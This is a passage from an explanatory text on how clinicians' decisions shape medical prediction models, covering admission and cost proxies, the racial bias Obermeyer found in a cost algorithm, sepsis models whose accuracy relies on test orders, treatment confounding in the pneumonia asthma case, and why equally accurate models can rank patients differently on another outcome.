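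The original model still lacked some information that doctors had. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECG traces for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors had apparently seen reassuring ECGs and decided against further tests. The original model's probabilities were too high for these patients, even though its ranking was useful.

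Hidden cues could also have affected the random forest trained on deaths in the triage data. Some patients with unremarkable vital signs were admitted because of something that the forest's 25 inputs did not include. If enough of them died, the forest may have learned to give high scores to similar patients, including many who went home and never needed intensive care. But if the regression for recorded deaths was trained on the same patients, hidden cues can explain the forest's lower result only if they distorted the forest's scores much more than the regression's. To look for this effect, a researcher could check whether the forest gave higher scores to patients with normal vital signs than to those with mildly abnormal ones.

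## Admission and spending as stand-ins for medical need

A model trained to predict admission avoids the missing labels behind these reversals. Admission then serves as a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for how badly a patient needs care. Hospitals have used spending in the same way. Models predict both well, but doctors' admission decisions and hospital bills also depend on things other than need.

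### How well models predict admission

In *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning*, Hong, Haimovich and Taylor (2018) used 560,486 visits to three emergency departments in one US hospital system. Their gradient-boosting model had an AUROC of 0.87 with triage information alone and 0.92 when they added patients' medical histories. Its performance did not clearly improve when they trained it on more than half of the available visits, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

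Most such studies use only past records. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, also asked triage nurses at six New York hospitals in the Mount Sinai system to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. They compared the nurses' 46,912 predictions, collected in September and October 2024, with those of a model trained on earlier visits. The model's AUROC was 0.894.

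| | Nurses | Model, flagging risks of 30% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Share of admissions predicted | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of predicted admissions that happened | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The first row makes both the nurses and the model look better than they are. The nurses' figures imply that doctors admitted about 19.5% of these patients, so predicting that every patient would go home would have been right about 80.5% of the time. Combining the nurses' answers with the model's in a vote did not improve accuracy, which is unsurprising because the model's inputs already included the nurse's triage level and notes.

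Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* (Dave, Robert and colleagues) reports an AUROC of 0.861 at two Montreal hospitals. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues) reports an AUROC of 0.870 on 183,789 visits from 2024 at three Mayo Clinic hospitals in different US states.

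In all these studies, the "correct" answer is a doctor's decision. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore can't show whether that decision was appropriate.

### What an admission label contains

Suppose, as in the funnel model, that a doctor admits patients whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The label then depends on both the estimate and the threshold, which may change with the number of free beds, the patient's circumstances at home and local custom.

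Risk clearly matters. In four hospital systems, doctors admitted most patients at triage level 1 and few at level 4.

| Hospital system | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 79% | 69% | 36% | 5% |
| Hong and colleagues' three departments | 86% | 55% | 29% | 2% |
| Mayo Clinic, three sites | 88% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 65% | 39% | 16% | 2% |

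But doctors in Boston admitted level-3 patients more than twice as often as those at Mount Sinai. As with the national data, sicker patients or a lower threshold for admission could explain the gap. The definition of admission also varies. The Mayo figures count observation stays, in which staff watch a patient for some hours before deciding whether to admit, while the Boston and Mount Sinai figures don't. The definition can also affect how predictable admission looks. Nover and colleagues cite a review in which counting observation and short stays as admissions raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.93.

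To test the effect of changing admission habits, Dave and colleagues trained a second model on visits from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on visits from 2022. Its AUROC was 0.853, only slightly below the original model's 0.861, but it predicted too many admissions. Of the patients it flagged, 45% were admitted, compared with 50% for the original model. They suggest that doctors had become stricter about admitting patients because beds were short after the pandemic began. That is plausible, but they did not compare admissions with bed occupancy, and the mix of patients may also have changed.

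In *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (Brown, Marostica and Martini, 2026), admission rates among 44 clinicians at one Mayo Clinic department ranged from 24.3% to 39.9%. Adding the clinician's identity to the models' inputs changed their AUROCs by less than 0.003. Brown and colleagues conclude that differences between patients, not clinicians' habits, explain the range.

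Their evidence doesn't settle this. The clinicians' rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points around an average of 31.2%. Even if habits explained all of that variation, ranking patients by their clinician's usual rate would give an AUROC of only about 0.55, compared with the observed 0.535, because rates vary much less between clinicians than risk does between patients. Adding the clinician's usual rate to a model with an AUROC of 0.89 would raise it by a few thousandths at most. A clinician's threshold can therefore determine what happens to a borderline patient while barely affecting the AUROC.

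Hong and colleagues also built a smaller model from triage level, medication counts, earlier hospital use and demographic details, including insurance, employment and marital status. Its AUROC was 0.91, even though it used no vital signs or chief complaint from the current visit. Some of these inputs indicate medical risk, since people who take many medicines are often ill. Others may show whether a patient has help at home or can afford follow-up care. One input was whether the patient's previous emergency visit had ended in admission, so the model's predictions relied partly on an earlier doctor's decision.

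### Equal risk, different decisions

Two hypothetical patients each have a 4% risk of dying in hospital. The first is admitted to a hospital with plenty of beds, where doctors admit anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. The second is sent home from a crowded hospital, where the threshold is 5.5%. A model that takes the hospital as an input can predict both decisions correctly, but it gives the first patient a much higher score. If the second patient's risk rose to 5%, the model would still correctly predict that she would go home, and would rank her below the first patient, who is in less danger.

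This can ruin a ranking. Suppose these hospitals see four groups of 1,000 patients each.

| Hospital | Risk of death | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of beds | 1% | Sent home |
| Plenty of beds | 2% | Admitted |
| Crowded | 5% | Sent home |
| Crowded | 6% | Admitted |

A model that gives every admitted patient a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0 has an AUROC of 1 for admission. Its AUROC for death is 0.54, counting the deaths that would occur if doctors admitted everyone. Ranking the same patients by their actual risk of death would give 0.67. Removing the hospital from the model's inputs would not help if the remaining inputs distinguished the four groups.

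The example is extreme because the two thresholds are far apart and all of the crowded hospital's patients are at higher risk. When doctors use similar thresholds, admission is a much better guide to risk.

### Admission thresholds for women and men

The funnel model of Sadhuka and colleagues estimates such thresholds from the Boston data, separately for women and men.

| Decision | Threshold for women (95% interval) | Threshold for men (95% interval) |
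|---|---|---|
| Admit to hospital | 0.43% (0.39% to 0.47%) | 0.32% (0.28% to 0.36%) |
| Admit to intensive care | 5.1% (4.8% to 5.3%) | 4.5% (4.3% to 4.7%) |

On these estimates, a doctor who judged that a woman and a man each had a 0.38% risk of death would admit the man and send the woman home. A model trained to predict admission, with sex among its inputs, could learn to score the man higher. Nurses also rated women as less urgent than men at the same estimated risk, but by less than 0.03 of a triage level.

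Sadhuka and colleagues stress that these differences are small and don't necessarily mean that doctors are biased. Thresholds may rise when intensive care is nearly full, and women may arrive at busier times, but the data can't show whether they do. Women and men could also differ in insurance or in illnesses that the model leaves out.

The estimates also assume that doctors admit patients only because of their risk of death. Most admitted patients are unlikely to die and need a bed for other reasons, such as surgery or intravenous antibiotics. If men more often arrive with problems that require admission but are rarely fatal, the model would estimate a lower threshold for men even if doctors treated both sexes alike.

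On the wards, 0.5% of women and 0.6% of men died. Women could have a lower death rate even if their threshold for admission was higher, because the threshold is the risk of the lowest-risk patients whom doctors admit, and the death rate is an average over everyone admitted.

### The same triage scores on three outcomes

Most admission studies fit a new model to each outcome, so they can't show how well a model fitted to one outcome predicts another. The Boston benchmark by Xie and colleagues also includes scores with fixed formulas. The Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS) was designed to predict death in hospital, and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART) to predict cardiac arrest on the wards. The National and Modified Early Warning Scores (NEWS and MEWS) use vital signs to identify patients who may be getting worse.

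| Score | AUROC, admission | AUROC, critical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's triage level (ESI) | 0.711 | 0.804 |
| CART | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| REMS | 0.672 | 0.686 |
| NEWS | 0.581 | 0.634 |
| MEWS | 0.559 | 0.613 |

Every score predicted critical outcomes better than admission, and MEWS predicted admission only a little better than chance. The Boston data lack a measure of consciousness that several of these scores normally use, which may have lowered their AUROCs. In the national data that Raita and colleagues used, the triage level also predicted critical care better than hospitalisation, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.69. Doctors admit people for many reasons besides immediate danger, so a measure of danger should predict admission less well.

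The random forest trained on deaths had an average AUROC of about 0.53. REMS was also designed to predict death, but it reached 0.686 at the same hospital for an outcome that consists mostly of transfers to intensive care. A score designed to predict death can therefore rank patients for intensive care well above chance, even with few inputs.

For returns within 72 hours, the triage level's AUROC was about 0.44, as calculated earlier. Xie and colleagues don't report AUROCs for the other scores on this outcome, but their preprint gives the average scores of patients who came back. If the scores are treated as normally distributed, these averages suggest AUROCs of roughly 0.50 for NEWS and MEWS and 0.45 for REMS and CART, all near or slightly below chance.

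The patients who came back had made an average of 6.1 emergency visits in the past year, compared with 1.6 for admitted patients, and 24.4% had a record of alcohol abuse, compared with 10.5%. Returns therefore seem to depend heavily on long-term problems that vital signs at triage don't measure.

### Spending in place of illness

Many US health systems offer extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs. Some choose who receives this support using commercial software that predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically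 selected patients for its extra-support programme if they scored above the 97th percentile.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so those with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8.

The gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score arose because the hospital and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors treat Black patients as reasons for the lower spending. They calculated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7%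 to 46.5%.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compares three models trained on the same patients with the same inputs but different targets. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, the paper measures what share of all costs and conditions the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for.

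| Training target | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own training target, but all did well above chance on the others. The 3% of patients chosen by the cost model had 10.5% of all chronic conditions, whereas a random 3% would have about 3%. The choice of target had a larger effect on who got help, with the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubling when the target changed from total cost to chronic conditions. A proxy can therefore work fairly well on average and still systematically underestimate one group's needs, which a single overall AUROC would not reveal.

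A count of chronic conditions may make patients with poor access to care look healthier than they are, because a condition appears in the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than white patients, the true gap in health between them was larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

### Testing decisions in place of heart disease

Researchers could also train a model to predict which emergency patients doctors test for a blocked heart artery. As with admission, every visit would have a label, either tested or not tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) instead used a model that predicted whether a test would lead to a stent or bypass surgery, and judged doctors' testing decisions against it across about 246,000 visits to one hospital.

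The study found two kinds of error in doctors' testing decisions. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was so low that the test was very unlikely to help. On average, testing cost about $90,000 for each year of life gained, which US health economists often consider acceptable, but it cost more than $1 million for the patients with the lowest predicted risk. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested, many of whom later had heart attacks or died.

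Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that doctors were ranking patients in the wrong order, because they both ordered wasteful tests and missed cases. Too much caution alone would have led to many wasteful tests but few missed cases, and too much reluctance to test would have led to the opposite. Doctors seemed to consider too few facts about each patient and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

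A model trained to predict doctors' testing decisions would reproduce these errors, more closely as its predictions became more accurate. It would give high scores to low-risk patients with chest pain and low scores to high-risk patients with less typical symptoms.

Some apparent mistakes may have been good decisions based on information the model lacked, such as the reassuring ECGs described earlier. But high-risk patients died less often on shifts with more testing, which suggests that some of the mistakes were real.

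### Planning beds

Admission is the right target for a hospital manager who needs to know how many beds to prepare tonight, because the manager wants to predict what doctors will do, including any effects of habit, crowding or a patient's circumstances at home. In HealthDay's *AI might be able to ease ER overcrowding and boarding* (2025), Jonathan Nover, who led the Mount Sinai study, compared such forecasts to how airlines and hotels use bookings to plan for demand. Earlier notice could reduce "boarding", in which admitted patients wait in the emergency department because no bed is free.

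A manager can estimate the number of beds needed by adding up patients' predicted probabilities of admission, so calibration is especially important. In the Mayo Clinic study of three hospitals, the best model initially overestimated admissions, and only about a third of patients with a predicted probability of 50% were admitted. For 100 such patients, a manager would have prepared 50 beds when about 33 were needed. Brown and colleagues largely corrected this by rescaling the probabilities. They suggest that forecasting total demand for beds may be the easiest use for hospitals to adopt.

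Reserving a bed for a particular patient is harder. At the 30% cut-off in the Mount Sinai study, about 39% of the patients the model flagged went home. Nover and colleagues warn that holding beds for such patients could keep others waiting. A higher cut-off would hold fewer beds unnecessarily but identify fewer admissions in advance. The study measured how accurate the predictions were but did not test whether using them shortened waits.

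The same model becomes risky if staff use it to decide whom to see first. Hong and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of admission "may serve as a proxy for acuity", including in decisions about emergency treatment. But a good bed forecast should reflect the hospital's own threshold for admission. If a crowded hospital sends home patients whom another hospital would admit, the forecast should give those patients a low probability of admission, even though they are in just as much danger.

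## Sepsis models that depend on what clinicians already suspect

Clinicians' decisions can affect a model through its inputs as well as its labels. A hospital record includes heart rates and blood pressures, but also the tests and drugs doctors ordered, often because they were worried about the patient. A model that uses those orders can predict a disease partly by detecting that a doctor already suspects it.

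Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a study of 29,647 adults, links timely antibiotics to lower mortality within 30 days. But the early symptoms are vague. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley says in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hospitals therefore want a model that detects sepsis before their staff would.

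### How an order becomes an input

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are developing sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 40 of the 50 and in 95 of the other 950, and order blood cultures for everyone they suspect. A model that gives a score of 1 to patients with a culture order and 0 to everyone else has an AUROC of 0.85, although it uses no information about anyone's body. An hour before the orders, every patient has a score of 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. The ten patients with sepsis whom the doctors missed never get a score of 1.

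The absence of a test can be informative too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney function. Doctors probably skipped the test in patients who looked well.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues' analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays. The models in that analysis used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

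A culture order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so a check for information from the future will not flag it. This differs from the leakage that Ramadan found in MIMIC studies, where models used diagnosis codes assigned after discharge.

### The Epic Sepsis Model before doctors act

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and its inputs included antibiotics.

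Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The researchers counted patients as septic if they met either of two US government definitions, one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one from the Medicare programme. The Medicare definition requires two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

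The researchers treated four kinds of order as evidence that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture and a test for lactate, which often rises in severe illness. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The hospital's alert threshold was 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Septic stays flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
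|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 doesn't measure early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient became septic. The 0.62 isn't a fair test either, because in 84.8% of septic stays a clinician had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Without the scores that followed those orders, the model did no better than chance.

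### What changed between 0.62 and 0.47

The researchers changed how much of each stay they used but kept the same model and definition of sepsis, so this drop has a different cause from one produced by changing the evaluation target. An earlier cut-off removes the orders that show clinicians suspect sepsis, but it also removes other data. Septic patients had a median of 22 clinical orders in their records when the first sign of suspicion appeared, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

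To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. The comparison model therefore showed more than half of the decline without using those orders. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much more Epic's model depended on clinicians' actions. It could be too low, because nurses may measure vital signs more often in patients who worry them, in which case the comparison model would also partly depend on clinicians' suspicion.

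The cut-off may also have lowered septic patients' highest scores relative to those of other patients. Septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours into their stay, enough time for about 15 scores at one every 20 minutes. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and those who never had any of the four orders could be scored until they went home, which makes about 258 scores over 86 hours. The highest of 258 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15, even if the two patients are equally ill. An AUROC slightly below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the model ranked patients backwards at any given moment, as the ECG models seem to have done.

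Using the highest score matches how the alerts worked, because a single score of 6 triggered one, so the result is a valid assessment of the alerts. Before clinicians acted, the model flagged one in five of the patients who developed sepsis, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop it. But the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement.

### The second version

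Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model. The study repeated Kamran and colleagues' check, using antibiotic, lactate and culture orders as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

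| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before criteria and any order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The 0.47 therefore applies only to the old model. Wong and colleagues also ran the old model silently on the same patients, and version 2 performed better at every site, both on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria and on those made before the first order.

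But some of the rise from 0.47 to 0.80 at Michigan probably reflects an easier task. The new study included emergency patients who went home, and half of the Michigan patients without sepsis left within about 17 hours, so they had less time to reach a high score by chance. Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. This removed 30% of septic patients at Michigan.

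Even the new model produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of septic patients, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local retraining on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospital system. Using one high score per patient, they got an AUROC of 0.86. When they checked hour by hour whether patients' recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. The model was much better at identifying which patients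 would become septic at some point than at predicting when they would.

### A label that waits for the doctor

Version 2 was trained on a different definition of sepsis from the one Kamran and colleagues used. It predicts Sepsis-3, an international definition that researchers usually apply to records by looking for worsening organ function together with a culture order and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected has no culture order, so the patient is counted as not having sepsis. Version 2 therefore partly predicts what doctors will do, as a model of admission does. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out sepsis that clinicians never treated.

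The definition also makes it harder to test whether a model can detect sepsis before clinicians do. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 silently during 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC of 0.89 did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order. But they had defined the onset of Sepsis-3 as the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. Nearly all scores from before onset were therefore also from before those orders, so excluding later scores could hardly have lowered the AUROC.

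The Medicare definition is a better test because sepsis onset then depends on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Under this definition, the AUROC fell only slightly, which is evidence that version 2 depends less on those two orders than the old model did.

Lactate orders are the exception, since excluding scores from after the first one lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly. They may be right, because a measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That would happen if this analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate order at some point. Sepsis is more common among these patients, and those with it are harder to distinguish from those without it, so restriction of range could explain much of the drop in AUROC.

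Hospital staff had trained this model on the Sepsis-3 definition. Its AUROC was higher on the Medicare definition (0.94) than on Sepsis-3, and lower on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition (0.85). The Medicare definition relies on abnormal vital signs and blood results, which are among the model's inputs, and that probably makes it easier to predict.

A model could predict the onset of Sepsis-3 perfectly and still alert clinicians after they had decided to treat. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An alert two hours before onset would therefore have come, on average,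 five hours after they would have started treatment.

Seven hours may overstate the delay on a busy ward because every case in the survey was sepsis, whereas doctors at work must pick out septic patients from many others with similar symptoms. At Michigan, clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before patients met the criteria, and more than 11 hours before in a quarter of cases. The studies use different definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in both, clinicians typically chose treatment before the label's onset time.

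### Checking whether a model is ahead of the clinicians

Yang and colleagues propose that hospitals answer two questions before they deploy a model.

1. Does the information behind the model's performance exist at the moment when staff most need help?
2. Has anyone shown that the model still performs well when those conditions change, for example at a hospital that orders tests differently?

Kamran and colleagues' results suggest that the answer to the first question was no for Epic's first model. The four-site study of version 2 partly answers both questions, but only for hospitals that retrained the model and only for patients whom doctors eventually treated.

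The claim that a model *recognises* deterioration before clinicians do is stronger, and Yang and colleagues add three tests for it. First, reviewers establish when the deterioration became recognisable. They read the record as it stood at a series of times, without seeing the model's scores or what happened next, and judge at each time whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. Second, researchers measure how well the model's scores match those judgements. Third, they compare the time of the model's alert with the first sign of clinical suspicion, such as a test order.

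Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in a patient's 2 a.m. record but clear deterioration in the 6 a.m. record, and a doctor orders a blood culture at 11 a.m. An alert at 1 a.m. would be a forecast, because it came before there was anything to recognise. An alert at 4 a.m. would be impossible to classify, because the deterioration could have begun before or after it. An alert at 8 a.m. would count as recognition three hours ahead of the order, and one at noon would be too late because the doctor had already ordered the culture.

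The tests avoid a weakness of Sepsis-3, which uses doctors' later actions to define the illness. They are laborious, however, and Yang and colleagues propose them without trying them on patient data. A doctor may also suspect sepsis for an hour before placing an order, so a model that flags sepsis before the order may still do so after the doctor suspected it.

### When treatment changes the outcome

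When clinicians recognize danger, they can also skew a model's predictions by changing what happens to the patient. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of death.

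According to Caruana and colleagues, doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The model correctly predicted deaths under the care patients actually received, but the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home.

Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, 20% would die if treated at home, and the average for all patients is 11%. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk for the asthma patients, so they would appear safe to treat at home. Sending them home would remove the care that kept their risk at 5%. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because those patients received the same care. Correcting it might lower the measured AUROC.

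Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway because, although it had learned the same asthma pattern, they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody would notice.

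Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the project to fit a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest, and they could inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

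A developer can delete or redraw such a curve, but the data don't show the correct one, because few patients with asthma went without the extra care. Fixing the curve therefore depends on medical knowledge and on someone finding the pattern surprising enough to question it.

Treatment could have had a similar effect in the Boston triage data. A model trained on deaths learns to give low scores to the kinds of patient that intensive care usually saves, although a good intensive-care score should rank them near the top. But this would also affect the regression trained on death, so it does not readily explain the random forest's much lower result. Test and treatment orders cannot explain it either, because neither model had them as inputs.

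### Suspicion as a legitimate input

A doctor's suspicion reflects things about the patient that the rest of the record often lacks, such as the grey, clammy skin in the earlier example, so leaving that suspicion out of a model can make its predictions worse. Dutta and colleagues suggest that future sepsis models might improve by using language models to extract suspicion of infection from clinicians' notes.

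Whether that is a good idea depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. If doctors have already ordered cultures and want to know which patients may soon need intensive care, there is no reason to withhold the orders from the model. Yang and colleagues accept this use if researchers have tested the model at that stage of care. A nurse's written concern could also be useful in an alert to a doctor who has not yet seen the patient.

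The argument is weaker for a model meant to find patients whom everyone has overlooked. In Kamran and colleagues' data, 573 of the 3,766 septic patients met the criteria before any of the four orders, and 228 of those never had any of the orders. A model that relies on orders has the least information about these patients. Because they are few, it could miss most of them and still have a high overall AUROC.

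Even where clinicians' suspicion is a suitable input, the orders used to infer it can change in meaning. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever, a lactate order no longer shows that a doctor is worried about the patient. A model trained under the old policy would then score many of these patients too high until the hospital retrains it.

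## Why equally accurate models differ on a new outcome

More than one model usually fits the training data well, and two that predict the training target equally well can rank patients very differently for another outcome. The choice of model may therefore explain part of the gap of about 0.12 in average AUROC between a random forest and a logistic regression that were both trained on deaths in Boston. Missing outcomes and recorded suspicion can't easily explain this gap, because they affect every model fitted to the same data.

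### Many models fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. These models can behave differently once conditions change, although developers often treat them as interchangeable.

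In one of the paper's experiments, D'Amour and colleagues used hospital records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours. They trained 15 recurrent neural networks, which read each record in time order, using three designs with five random starting points each. All 15 did about equally well on held-out patients. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and left out blood tests with little bearing on the kidneys, both of which reflect hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys. These changes flipped some of the networks' yes-or-no decisions, and the number of flips depended on the random starting point.

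The outcome in that experiment was kidney injury throughout. When the outcome changes, the angle formula given earlier shows how much two equally good models can differ on the new one. Suppose the best linear scores for death and for intensive care each have an AUROC of 0.85 for their own outcome, and the angle between them is 60°. A trained death model will differ from the best death score by some angle smaller than 60°, and this error may point towards the best intensive-care score, away from it or sideways.

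| Angle from the best death score | AUROC for death | Lowest possible AUROC for intensive care | Highest possible AUROC for intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8° | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 26° | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Two models that each miss by 26°, in opposite directions, would both have an AUROC of 0.82 for death, but one would score 0.53 for intensive care and the other 0.80. The error affects the death AUROC much less because a cosine changes slowly near 0° and quickly near 60°. These two intensive care scores are the extremes for an error of this size. With 25 inputs, most errors would point largely sideways, and a purely sideways error of 26° gives 0.68 for intensive care.

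### How forests and regressions learn from rare deaths

A model's errors depend on how it learns. *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a forest arrives at a probability. The steps below apply that description to deaths.

1. Draw a random sample of the training patients with replacement, so that about 63% of them appear in it at least once.
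2. Pick a few inputs at random, often the square root of the total (five of Boston's 25), and split the sample at the value of one input that best separates deaths from survivors.
3. Keep splitting each group in the same way until the groups reach a minimum size. This completes one tree.
4. Grow several hundred trees. A new patient's predicted risk is the share of deaths in the final group she falls into, averaged over the trees.

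The minimum group size matters a lot when deaths are rare. Suppose two patients have a 4% and a 2% risk of death, and a model estimates each risk by counting deaths among similar training patients. If it counts five patients for each, both counts are usually zero, and the model ranks the higher-risk patient first only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. This rises to 71% with 50 patients each and 97% with 500. A forest averages over trees that group patients differently, so each estimate draws on more patients than one final group contains, but small groups still make the estimates noisy.

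A logistic regression estimates one weight per input from all the patients at once. With 25 inputs and about 2,200 deaths among the women in Boston, there are close to 90 deaths per weight. Each death slightly shifts every patient's predicted risk, and patients with similar inputs always get similar risks. However, a regression misses any pattern that its formula can't represent.

Barreñada and colleagues plotted the risks that a regression and a random forest predicted for women with ovarian tumours. The regression's risks changed smoothly with age and a blood marker, while the forest's rose in spikes around individual training patients who had the outcome. Where several such patients were close together, the spikes merged into a broad area of high risk that also held for new patients. Isolated spikes did not hold, because new cases occurred at other combinations of age and marker level.

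The comparison of the two methods used three datasets and a version of the AUROC for more than two outcomes. This version is the chance of correctly picking out the patient with a given outcome from a group containing one patient with each outcome.

| Prediction | Chance level | Forest, training patients | Forest, new patients | Regression, training patients | Regression, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
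| Type of ovarian tumour | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Survival or cause of death after head injury | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
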